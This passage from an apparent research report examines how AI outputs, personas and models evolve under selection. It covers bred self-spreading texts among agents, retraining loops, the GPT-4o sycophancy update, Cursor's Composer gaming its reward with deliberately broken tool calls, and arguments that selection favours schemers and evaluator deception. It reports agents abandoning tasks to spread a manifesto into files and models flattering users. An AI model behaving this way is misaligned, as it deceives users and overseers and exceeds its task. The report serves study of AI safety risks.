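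One reader objected that biological parasites evolve by selection because they have no alternative, whereas a model can redesign its message directly if it can predict how people or other models will respond. One response was that models may do some of this, but that the process resembles human culture, in which people improved their food preparation for centuries without knowing why it worked. Any one model's reasoning would cover only a small part of the possibilities. Selection can also get past defences without any persona trying to evade them. For example, if people screen out deceptive personas, sincere ones that happen to spread well will remain.

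In this report's terms, the disagreement is about how well guided the variation is. If a model can write a highly contagious text on request, selection can do little to make the text more contagious.

### Text passed from model to model

Researchers can study inheritance more cleanly by removing people from the process. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models* (2024), Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues repeatedly gave a small model its own last output as the next prompt. The process ended when the same text kept returning at regular intervals, and so reproduced itself through the model. This took a median of 13 steps for a Qwen model with half a billion weights and 21 for TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion. Mistral, with 7 billion, took about 191 steps.

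The surviving texts were bland. The two smaller models mostly settled on offers of help, and in the Mistral example two nearly identical paragraphs about ethical collaboration alternated, with slight changes of wording. In another experiment, all three models took turns rewriting a small shared set of texts. TinyDolphin always answered in English, so the other languages soon disappeared. One run began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, after more than 900 messages, ended with comments on faulty web-page code. These texts could copy themselves, but they had become common because of the models' tendencies and did nothing else of note.

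Convergence also happens before texts become identical. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 texts through chains of 50 retellings, using six models and three instructions. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was, then fitted a line that predicts the final value of a property from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial.

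The slope s is the fraction of the original difference between texts that survives. If s is 0.1, two stories that started 1,000 characters apart in length end about 100 apart. Perez and colleagues use the term "attractor" for the value the texts move towards, which is I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s.

They found an attractor in every condition, but any slope between −1 and 1 counts as one, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was weakest when models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. The attractors also depended on the model. For instance, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them.

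### Why convergence stops gains from accumulating

An attractor limits what selection can achieve, as poor copying did in DarwinTunes. If each round of selection moves a text one unit away from the attractor and the next copy preserves a fraction r of the total distance, selection can move the text at most 1/(1 − r) units away.

If a strong attractor leaves only 1 per cent of the original difference after 50 retellings, and each retelling removes the same share of what remains, r is about 0.91 and the ceiling is about 11 units. A thousand rounds of selection would then achieve hardly more than fifty. If the first retelling removes 99 per cent, the ceiling is barely above one unit, and people have to start almost from nothing each time.

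A model can also keep changing a text without making progress. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly rewrote itself in a "happiness mode". It invented named personas, each of which criticized the one before, but the same few kept coming back. In one run of about 20 rounds, the Gardener appeared four times and the Weaver and the Prism three times each. In "improvement mode", which used a different instruction, the personas formed a progression instead of a cycle.

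Text that models converge on may still spread well. If models tend toward themes that people like to share, such text could become very common, but this would be due to the models' tendencies, and further rounds of copying would not improve it. Copying and pasting avoids convergence, so the seeds and spores that people pasted unchanged could have accumulated improvements, if anyone was making them.

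### Texts bred to spread among agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text can overcome this drift. The researchers used agents that could write to their own files, and evolved texts to make one agent adopt an idea and pass it to others. A language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the texts, and the researchers kept those that spread best, so this was directed selection with guided variation.

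In one set-up, two agents met briefly, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The agent that had adopted the idea being spread then met a new agent, and the chain continued for up to ten meetings. Many ideas lost much of their content as the agents retold them. An argument for American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. A call for AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the notion of a "chain of minds". The diluted versions spread just as well as the originals, so an idea could keep spreading without its original message.

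The breeding process solved this problem by producing texts with an instruction to copy them word for word. These texts kept their content and spread at a steady rate. If an agent passes a text on with probability p at each meeting, the text multiplies when agents meet more than 1/p others on average. Agents that had saved a text in the file containing their basic instructions passed it on 55 per cent of the time, so two meetings each would be enough for it to multiply. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on 17 per cent of the time and would need about six.

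Some agents pursued the idea in several ways. Those running Gemini 3 Flash, for example, abandoned their programming task, recruited others and wrote code to insert their manifesto into every file. A text gave capable models a new goal, although the researchers had bred the texts for that purpose. The agents were worse at working around obstacles. When the first agent could contact only one other, the idea rarely reached the rest of the group.

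The experiment also suggests that the themes of the spiral style come from the models themselves, before any selection. Many of the successful texts mentioned resonance, nodes, consciousness or continuity, much like the posts on Reddit. To check whether selection had introduced these themes, Papadopoulos and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 for fresh texts that had been through no selection. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96 per cent of the fresh texts and 99 per cent of the evolved ones. Resonance appeared in 29 per cent of the fresh texts and 22 per cent of the evolved ones. Most other models they tried had the same bias. Texts without the themes spread somewhat less well on average, so selection could also have favoured the themes.

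Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the texts on, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas protected susceptible models almost completely. The same breeding method failed when agents communicated through posts on a simulated social network. The agents were more suspicious there, and unrelated posts diluted the message.

### Public networks of AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a real network of this kind. It works like Reddit, but AI agents write the posts, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in its first eight months. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for texts that promote their own copying. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had been very successful.

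The network does have selection. The top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes, according to a study cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). If agents copied posts in proportion to their upvotes, that would amount to about three bits of selection per round, by the same Kullback–Leibler measure as before. But upvoting a post doesn't copy it, and the network's heredity is much weaker than its selection. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) finds that the usual agent software doesn't save what an agent reads in its feed, so the agent returns with no record of it. Posts can still influence later posts while they remain visible, which makes the network a kind of shared memory.

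*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, drifted away from their stated personas and adopted each community's norms. Individual agents adjusting to their surroundings would produce this pattern, so it does not establish that the population evolved.

Studies of whether mood spreads from posts to replies give mixed results. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined almost 2.9 million posts and found that negative posts drew many more replies, but that most of the replies were neutral. *MoltNet* found that early hostility made later replies in the same thread more hostile. The neutral replies resemble the drift in retelling chains, where a text can attract attention without passing on the quality that attracted it.

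In all of these studies, people own the agents, write their instructions and may post through them. This is a weakness because a few owners may be the reason a text spreads on Moltbook.

### The missing measurement

Nobody has shown that selection among users makes later seeds or spores spread better than earlier ones. The closest result is from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who report some evidence that their texts adapted through selection when the chains of agents ran for longer. Those texts came from a directed breeding programme and already contained instructions for exact copying, advantages that texts on Reddit may lack.

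The comparison is feasible for spiral personas. Lopez has begun to archive spores, and many seeds still have their posting dates. Researchers could give seeds from April 2025 and from later months to the same model, record how often each seed produces a persona, and ask people which of the resulting texts they would pass on. They would also need a control like the one in the simulated market. A model would rewrite the early seeds the same number of times, and nobody would choose among the results. The later seeds would provide evidence of selection only if they outperformed these rewritten seeds.

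## Selected AI outputs that return as training data

When people have a model rewrite a shared text, each rewrite moves the text back towards what that model tends to write, which limits how far selection can change it. But if the outputs that people keep become training data for the next model, that model will tend to write more like them, and the next round of selection starts from there. The new model's weights then store the preference, so it survives even if every copy of the original outputs disappears.

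Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each prompt, and a user who likes one can request a larger version. The JourneyDB dataset collects only the enlarged images, and developers can train new models on it. Choosing one of four images supplies at most two bits of information. If people repeatedly copied and changed a single image, its lineage would gain at most two bits per round. But a million users choosing images for a million different prompts supply up to two million bits, and training can use all of them because gradient descent uses every selected image to adjust all the model's weights.

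### Where repeated retraining leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove that this loop optimizes whatever the users prefer. In their model, r(x) measures how much users like an output x. A user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model learns to produce the picked outputs in the same proportions. If pₜ(x) is the probability of output x in round t, the update rule is

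pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is K times the average probability that x wins against K − 1 other outputs from the same model. H can't exceed K, so a round supplies at most log₂ K bits about the answer to any one prompt.

Suppose one output in a thousand has a trait, and users are twice as likely to pick an output with the trait as one without it. If they choose from four outputs, H is 4 × 2/(2 + 3), or 1.6, while the trait is rare. The trait reaches half of all outputs after 15 rounds.

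The average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r)/e^r*,

where r* is the highest value of r that the first model can reach. The gain is therefore large while outputs differ a lot in appeal, and it shrinks as they become alike. In the end, the model produces only the outputs that users like best.

The proof assumes that all users share the same unchanging tastes, that the first model occasionally comes close to r*, and that each new model exactly copies the distribution of picked outputs. An output with zero probability therefore stays at zero. Under these assumptions, retraining can make a rare ability common but can't create a new one. Real networks generalize from their training data and might go further, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

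Ferbach and colleagues also connect the loop with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains a model towards highly rated outputs and penalizes it for moving away from the original model. When K is very large, t rounds of retraining give the same result as one run of this method with a penalty of 1/t. A developer can therefore get the effect of more rounds by lowering the penalty in a single run.

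Mixing in other data slows the loop or stops it. Suppose picked outputs make up a fifth of the training data, and the rest comes from a fixed source in which the trait keeps its original frequency of 0.1 per cent. The trait then settles at about 0.12 per cent of outputs. It can become common only if H times the share of picked outputs exceeds one, which means a share above 62.5 per cent when H is 1.6. The error threshold in genomes depends on the same kind of balance.

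Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator ten times on its own small pictures of animals and vehicles. Each time they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier recognized as planes. The generator ended up producing almost nothing but planes. In another run they favoured pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed, and the classes it was more confident about still became much more common than others. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average score still rose before levelling off.

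Real users' tastes also change with what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training loop in which preferences drift towards the model's average output. Without outside data, an output with a large enough head start takes over, and users come to prefer it. Many different outputs could take over, so the result depends on where the loop started. With enough outside data, the loop reaches the same result from any starting point. The proof seems to need a lot of outside data, since its bounds imply that picked outputs must make up less than a sixth of the total even when preferences are very weak. Less outside data may be enough in practice.

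### Drift and selection in public text

Much of the AI text that people publish was never chosen over an alternative. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) separates what happens to such text from the effects of selection, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its agents choose each word by counting which words followed the last few words in the public text. They publish what they write, and the next agents learn from the resulting text.

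Drift occurs even if nobody prefers one text to another. If a word has frequency p, the probability that it is missing from a new batch of M words is (1 − p)^M. A word that occurs once per 100,000 words has a 30 per cent chance of being missing from a batch of 120,000 words, the size that Riis used in an experiment with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. If the new batch replaces all the old text, a missing word can't return. On average the frequency of a rare word doesn't change, but chance eventually eliminates many rare words and phrases, and the text becomes more generic.

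Riis then gives the agents the ability to look several words ahead and considers two rules for publication:

- **Descriptive publication** mirrors the existing text. Agents publish whatever they find likely, and the public text gradually loses any pattern longer than their short memory. Looking ahead then no longer helps, because the text contains nothing that a short memory can't reproduce.
- **Normative publication** rewards quality, correctness or novelty. If the standard requires patterns that a short memory can't produce, those patterns persist.

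People who share AI outputs select them by a mix of normative and descriptive rules. A programmer who publishes only code that passes its tests applies a normative rule, while someone who posts an essay because it sounds like other essays is closer to applying a descriptive one.

Agents with a memory of a few words can't follow an argument or carry out a plan, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave like them. Like these agents, though, any model trained to predict the next word learns the patterns of the public text as far as its design allows. The normative result also assumes the quality standard. It shows that a good filter can preserve complex text, but not that readers will act as one.

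Even a good filter can remove useful training data. Riis points out that finished proofs and working programs don't include the failed attempts behind them, which could help a model learn to debug or search. An optimizer has to try another approach when its first one fails, and a model trained only on successes might see too few examples of how to do this.

### Models tuned for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen and Llama, on outputs that a simulated audience preferred. The models had three tasks: writing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each task used 1,024 products, candidates or news articles. The model wrote two versions for each one, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In the simpler method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most of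 the audience preferred. The majority's choice between two versions supplies at most one bit, so these choices added at most 128 bytes of information per task. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with the second method:

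| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

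Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6 per cent, was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Most of the other increases were small. The tenth rate, for Llama's disinformation on social media, fell.

The trained models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of comparisons with the originals. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading even though they hardly became more popular, so the audience's preference may not explain all of the change. The main comparison has no control model trained on randomly chosen messages.

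### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

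Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave it to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive feedback. The same user preference had therefore helped both to train the model and to get it released.

According to people involved in the training, quoted in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o also learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. At up to one bit per choice, these could provide millions of bits a day. But the choices changed how the model treated people much more than they changed its abilities. Early versions that relied heavily on them hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

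### A habit that spread through training data

All of this can happen through ratings alone, without a model's outputs returning as text. In a later case, the outputs themselves were used in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward for playful style happened to favour mentions of such creatures. The model then mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of its outputs as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit.

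The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Its responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The habit still spread to other personalities. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the same habit, Gizmodo reported in *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

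The goblin habit was unintended. It only had to occur in outputs that a reward favoured for another reason, and it didn't need to please users more than other playful answers did.

### Training on user acceptances

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs a much faster loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

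0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. The actual reward is more complicated, but it works on the same principle.

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours. If each request led to a suggestion and Cursor used the responses to all of them, one step would use six times as many outcomes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire reinforcement learning run.

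The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. For the same number of requests, they therefore accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that each cycle uses billions of tokens and can produce a new version in about five hours. In a test on users, 2.28 per cent more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are modest for so much data, and the researchers note that the signal is noisy and requires large batches.

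Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor initially discarded any attempt that included an incorrect tool call, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. User responses are only part of the training. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a later version that also learned from many artificial tasks with automatic tests.

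### What motivations the loop favours

Composer's broken calls could be a narrow habit or part of a general aim of avoiding low scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a way to compare such explanations. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motivation do well by this standard:

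- A *fitness-seeker* aims to be selected, or aims for something closely tied to selection, such as a high reward.
- A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain influence later.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motivations and habits, such as agreeing with the user, that together earn a high reward.

All three can behave identically during training and then act very differently in new situations, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes.

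An approval loop would probably produce habits most easily, because models can already agree and flatter, and training only has to make them do it more often. But flattery annoys some users, so a model that seeks approval by working out what each person wants to hear would do better across a large and varied public than one that flatters out of habit. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, misalignment in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking.

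A researcher could distinguish a habit of agreeing from approval-seeking by having users reward disagreement. A model that sought approval would start to argue, and so pass the behavioural test for an optimizer, while a model with only the habit would keep agreeing.

It is less clear whether this selection favors schemers. Composer's users typically respond within an hour, so their feedback can't directly reward a plan that takes a year to succeed. A schemer could still be selected by giving users what they want in the meantime. The behavioral selection model also leaves out cultural evolution among AI systems and an AI's reflection on its own goals, both of which its author considers important.

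*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows how selection can favour harmful traits that a test fails to detect. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a separate true value. When the two are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs start out "deceptive", with a good score but a negative true value. Selection on the score raises that share to about 35 per cent, because it removes low-scoring beliefs whatever their true value. When the score matches the true value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remain. The simulated beliefs are only numbers, but selecting outputs by users' thumbs-up ratings could have a similar effect if users reward answers without checking them.

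Personas could enter training data by attracting attention, even if users don't prefer them. Suppose one persona tells users that it is conscious and asks them to spread the word, while another asks them to delete the conversation. People write about the first, and some of what they write enters later training data, while the second leaves nothing to train on. Over several generations of models, this would favour vocal, provocative personas, including spiral personas, and make them easier to elicit. But a model trained on a lot of text about a persona doesn't necessarily adopt its goals.

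### Direction and speed

Programmers accept Cursor's suggestions without any particular future model in mind. But Cursor turns their choices into a score and trains for it, so the loop as a whole is directed selection. OpenAI directed selection in the same way when it used thumbs-up ratings. Both developers directed selection only toward what they measured. Nobody scored GPT-4o's answers for flattery or Composer's for broken calls, so these traits spread without anyone choosing them.

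Developers can also overrule users. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people were still using the model every day. But developers have to notice a trait before they can remove it, and OpenAI's tests had missed the flattery.

The least directed route is through the public web. People publish the outputs they like, and a developer later collects the text to train a new model. The developer filters the text for quality and chooses the training method, but has no reason to check which personas or phrases have become more common. This route is also the slowest, since anything people publish after the developer collects the data can only affect a later model.

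The trait that needed 15 rounds to reach half of all outputs would take about three days to do so at Cursor's pace of one version every five hours. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates in just under a year, it would take almost three years. If the outputs have to wait for a new base model and the developer trains one a year, it would take 15 years. Even that assumes training only on selected outputs. On the web, other text dilutes them, and a trait with so small an advantage would stay rare unless selected AI outputs made up most of the training data.

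## Whether AI systems are bred or left to evolve

OpenAI and Cursor chose what to measure and trained their models for it, as an animal breeder might. Flattery and broken tool calls spread anyway, which looks more like evolution in the wild. Researchers have argued since 2023 about which comparison fits. The answer affects which traits to expect, because breeders mostly get what they select for, while in the wild, whatever reproduces best becomes common.

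### From competition to selfishness

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition among companies and armed forces already exposes AI systems to natural selection. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread further than others. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, which he defines as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Competition also makes it harder for people to correct the outcome. In one of his examples, a careless company tells its agents not to get caught breaking the law, while a careful one tells them never to break it. The careless company's agents tend to win because they have more options.

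In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The two philosophers argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody guides the selection.

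Their framework comes from a later book by Godfrey-Smith, who places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. These include copying fidelity, whether small changes usually have small effects, and whether individuals succeed through their own features or through luck. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be a marginal case. Most computer viruses are marginal, for example, because they copy themselves without varying. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI and typical biological evolution is that intelligent people direct the process, especially the selection. The table applies some of these dimensions to company models and to the texts that users share:

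| | Typical biological evolution | Models from AI companies | Prompts and personas that users share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact copies, but new versions may be redesigned | Exact if pasted, poor if retold |
| Changes | Mostly small | Often large | From one phrase to a complete rewrite |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Ideas from many competitors | Often from several texts |
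| Who selects | Nobody | Mainly the developer | Each user separately |

Shared texts differ from company models most clearly in the last row.

### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated by this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as people have bred fighting dogs.

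In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control, as it does among some digital organisms. The three argue that AI is moving towards the second scenario. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Even if the developer selected for docility, a platform may later select for engagement, and attackers may select for skill at carrying out attacks.

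In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious, with no central programme. People with different tastes also select for different traits, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. If a platform or a criminal selects for a harmful trait, someone wanted that trait, just as tobacco companies wanted addictive cigarettes. PNAS published a condensed version of this reply in July 2026.

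Boudry also disputes the three researchers' use of the Darwin Gödel Machine as one example of movement towards an ecosystem. People chose the benchmarks that determined which of its agents reproduced, so its selection was directed, in this report's terms.

Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without supervision. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability to copy, but think the ability could allow an ecosystem to form. For an ecosystem to form, the copies would also have to vary and pass on their differences.

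Once that happened, attempts to remove the copies could make the problem worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose one copy in 10,000 is a resistant variant, and a filter removes half of the resistant copies but 99 per cent of the ordinary ones. If the survivors multiply again after each round, the variant makes up 0.5 per cent of the population after one round, 20 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three.

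Boudry accepts this argument but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a true catastrophe. A reader of the essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. An escaped AI system might likewise keep some of its docility, at least until selection removed it.

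### Whether selection for ability weakens control

Müller and colleagues see another difference between AI and farm animals. Farmers selected for traits such as coat colour or milk yield, which didn't make the animals harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people or escaping. Boudry replies that people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control.

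The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, however good it becomes. An agent that writes code and sends messages could use those same skills to get around restrictions. But Boudry is right that ability alone doesn't give an agent a reason to do so. Selection for ability could make an existing harmful goal more dangerous without creating one.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce 3,000 failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged dogs by behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However,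 a misjudged dog does limited damage, whereas a developer may run a misjudged model in millions of conversations.

The two sides also disagree about how long dangerous drives would take to evolve. In the first essay, Boudry writes that a desire for dominance or self-preservation would have to be programmed or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". In the second essay, the figure is millions of rounds. Neither essay includes a calculation. Müller and colleagues think that nobody should be confident about the timescale, because AI companies disclose little and AI progress could speed itself up. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against severe threats before the science is certain. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. For example, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine over blood clots, although Covid itself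 caused far more of them.

Boudry's figures are more plausible for a drive that evolves from nothing through blind variation. Language models have already learned from human writing how characters behave when they want to survive, and selecting one of these characters would take far fewer bits of selection. The character might disappear when the conversation ends, so the model would still lack the kind of drive Boudry has in mind, which persists in every context. But someone who saves the text that calls up the character can bring it back.

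### Components and whole systems

Boudry takes another objection from Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for work on nanotechnology, who argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures, while whole systems don't face pressure to survive. Many AI products are also loose collections of models. A product may use dozens of them for brief tasks, with no lasting entity that could benefit from survival. Boudry concludes that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because whether it is copied doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

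Selection on components can still produce traits that serve a whole. An animal's genes are components too, but they mostly pass to the next generation through the same offspring, so genes that help the animal survive and reproduce tend to spread together. Drexler's argument is strongest where components aren't kept or discarded together. If a company can replace the model that searches documents and keep the one that writes answers, selection does little to favor traits in either model that protect the product as a whole.

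The argument is weaker when people copy an agent's instructions, tools and saved memories as a package. These parts then spread or disappear together, so an instruction that makes users keep the package also preserves everything else in it.

How a deployed model treats its users can also affect whether it stays in service. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because users campaigned for it. But this was one decision about one model, and keeping a model in service doesn't create varied descendants of it.

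### Many users and no plan

Whether many users count as breeders depends partly on definitions. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims for a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry counts both as domestication, but in this report's terms, unconscious selection is undirected.

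It matters more whether people get the traits they want. A poodle breeder wants fluffy dogs and gets them. Selection for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, is harder to classify. Suppose two personas give equally useful answers, but one ends each conversation by hinting at something it will reveal tomorrow. Its users come back more often, so they pass on 10 per cent more copies in each round. If it starts with 1 per cent of all copies, it will have more than half after 49 rounds. No user has to compare the two personas or want the hints, so "many breeders" describes this process poorly.

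A company that trains a model to increase engagement directs selection towards engagement, but not necessarily towards the habits that produce it. *The sterile society* describes recommendation systems and language models that continually update their criteria for success from users' behaviour. In such a system, people may not even specify in detail what counts as success.

Boudry and Friederich's own account of culture supports a similar distinction. They regard cultural evolution as relatively blind when people copy songs, beliefs or rituals without much thought, and note that it can produce addictions and superstitions. A persona that spreads because users feel unable to delete it is closer to this than to dog breeding.

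Diverse aims give less protection than Boudry suggests. Suppose half of all users prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and everyone copies prompts from the same collection. The two preferences roughly cancel out, but if some feature makes prompts easier to share, both groups will spread it. If the groups keep separate collections, each will develop its own style, as dog breeders did, but the feature can still spread in both. Diverse selection therefore works against traits that only some users favour, but not against traits that help a text spread among everyone.

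Such traits need not include power-seeking. A short, funny prompt, for example, is easy to share and harmless. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can still produce a result nobody wants, and this happened among Willis and colleagues' simulated users.

Instead of sorting every system into one of two scenarios, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties:

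- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether something changes them, such as rewriting or further training;
- whether rewards, engagement, market success or survival favour some versions;
- whether the system can reach outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computers.

Spiral personas had some of these properties, but they depended on people to copy and post them, so they were some way from being an independent population. However, users who wanted to help could supply much of what the personas lacked.

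### When AI systems design their successors

People can control reproduction completely and still select for a trait they don't want. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) analyses a population in which AI programs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. In this report's terms, the programs guide the variation and people direct the selection.

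If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the amount of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t).

Here fₘ, the fitness of program m, is the computing power that people give to its successors, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs program n. A program's long-term success depends on how fast all its descendants together multiply per generation. Its own fitness doesn't determine this, because programs can design successors very different from themselves.

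Average fitness could fall indefinitely if every program designed a worse one. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only produces further copies with the same fitness. Locked copies preserve the fitness already reached when other successors turn out worse.

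If misleading human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception. Suppose one program receives 8 units of computing power for its ability, and another equally able program receives 9 because it makes its work look better than it is. If both only copy themselves, the deceptive program's share of the population grows from one in a thousand to half in 59 generations.

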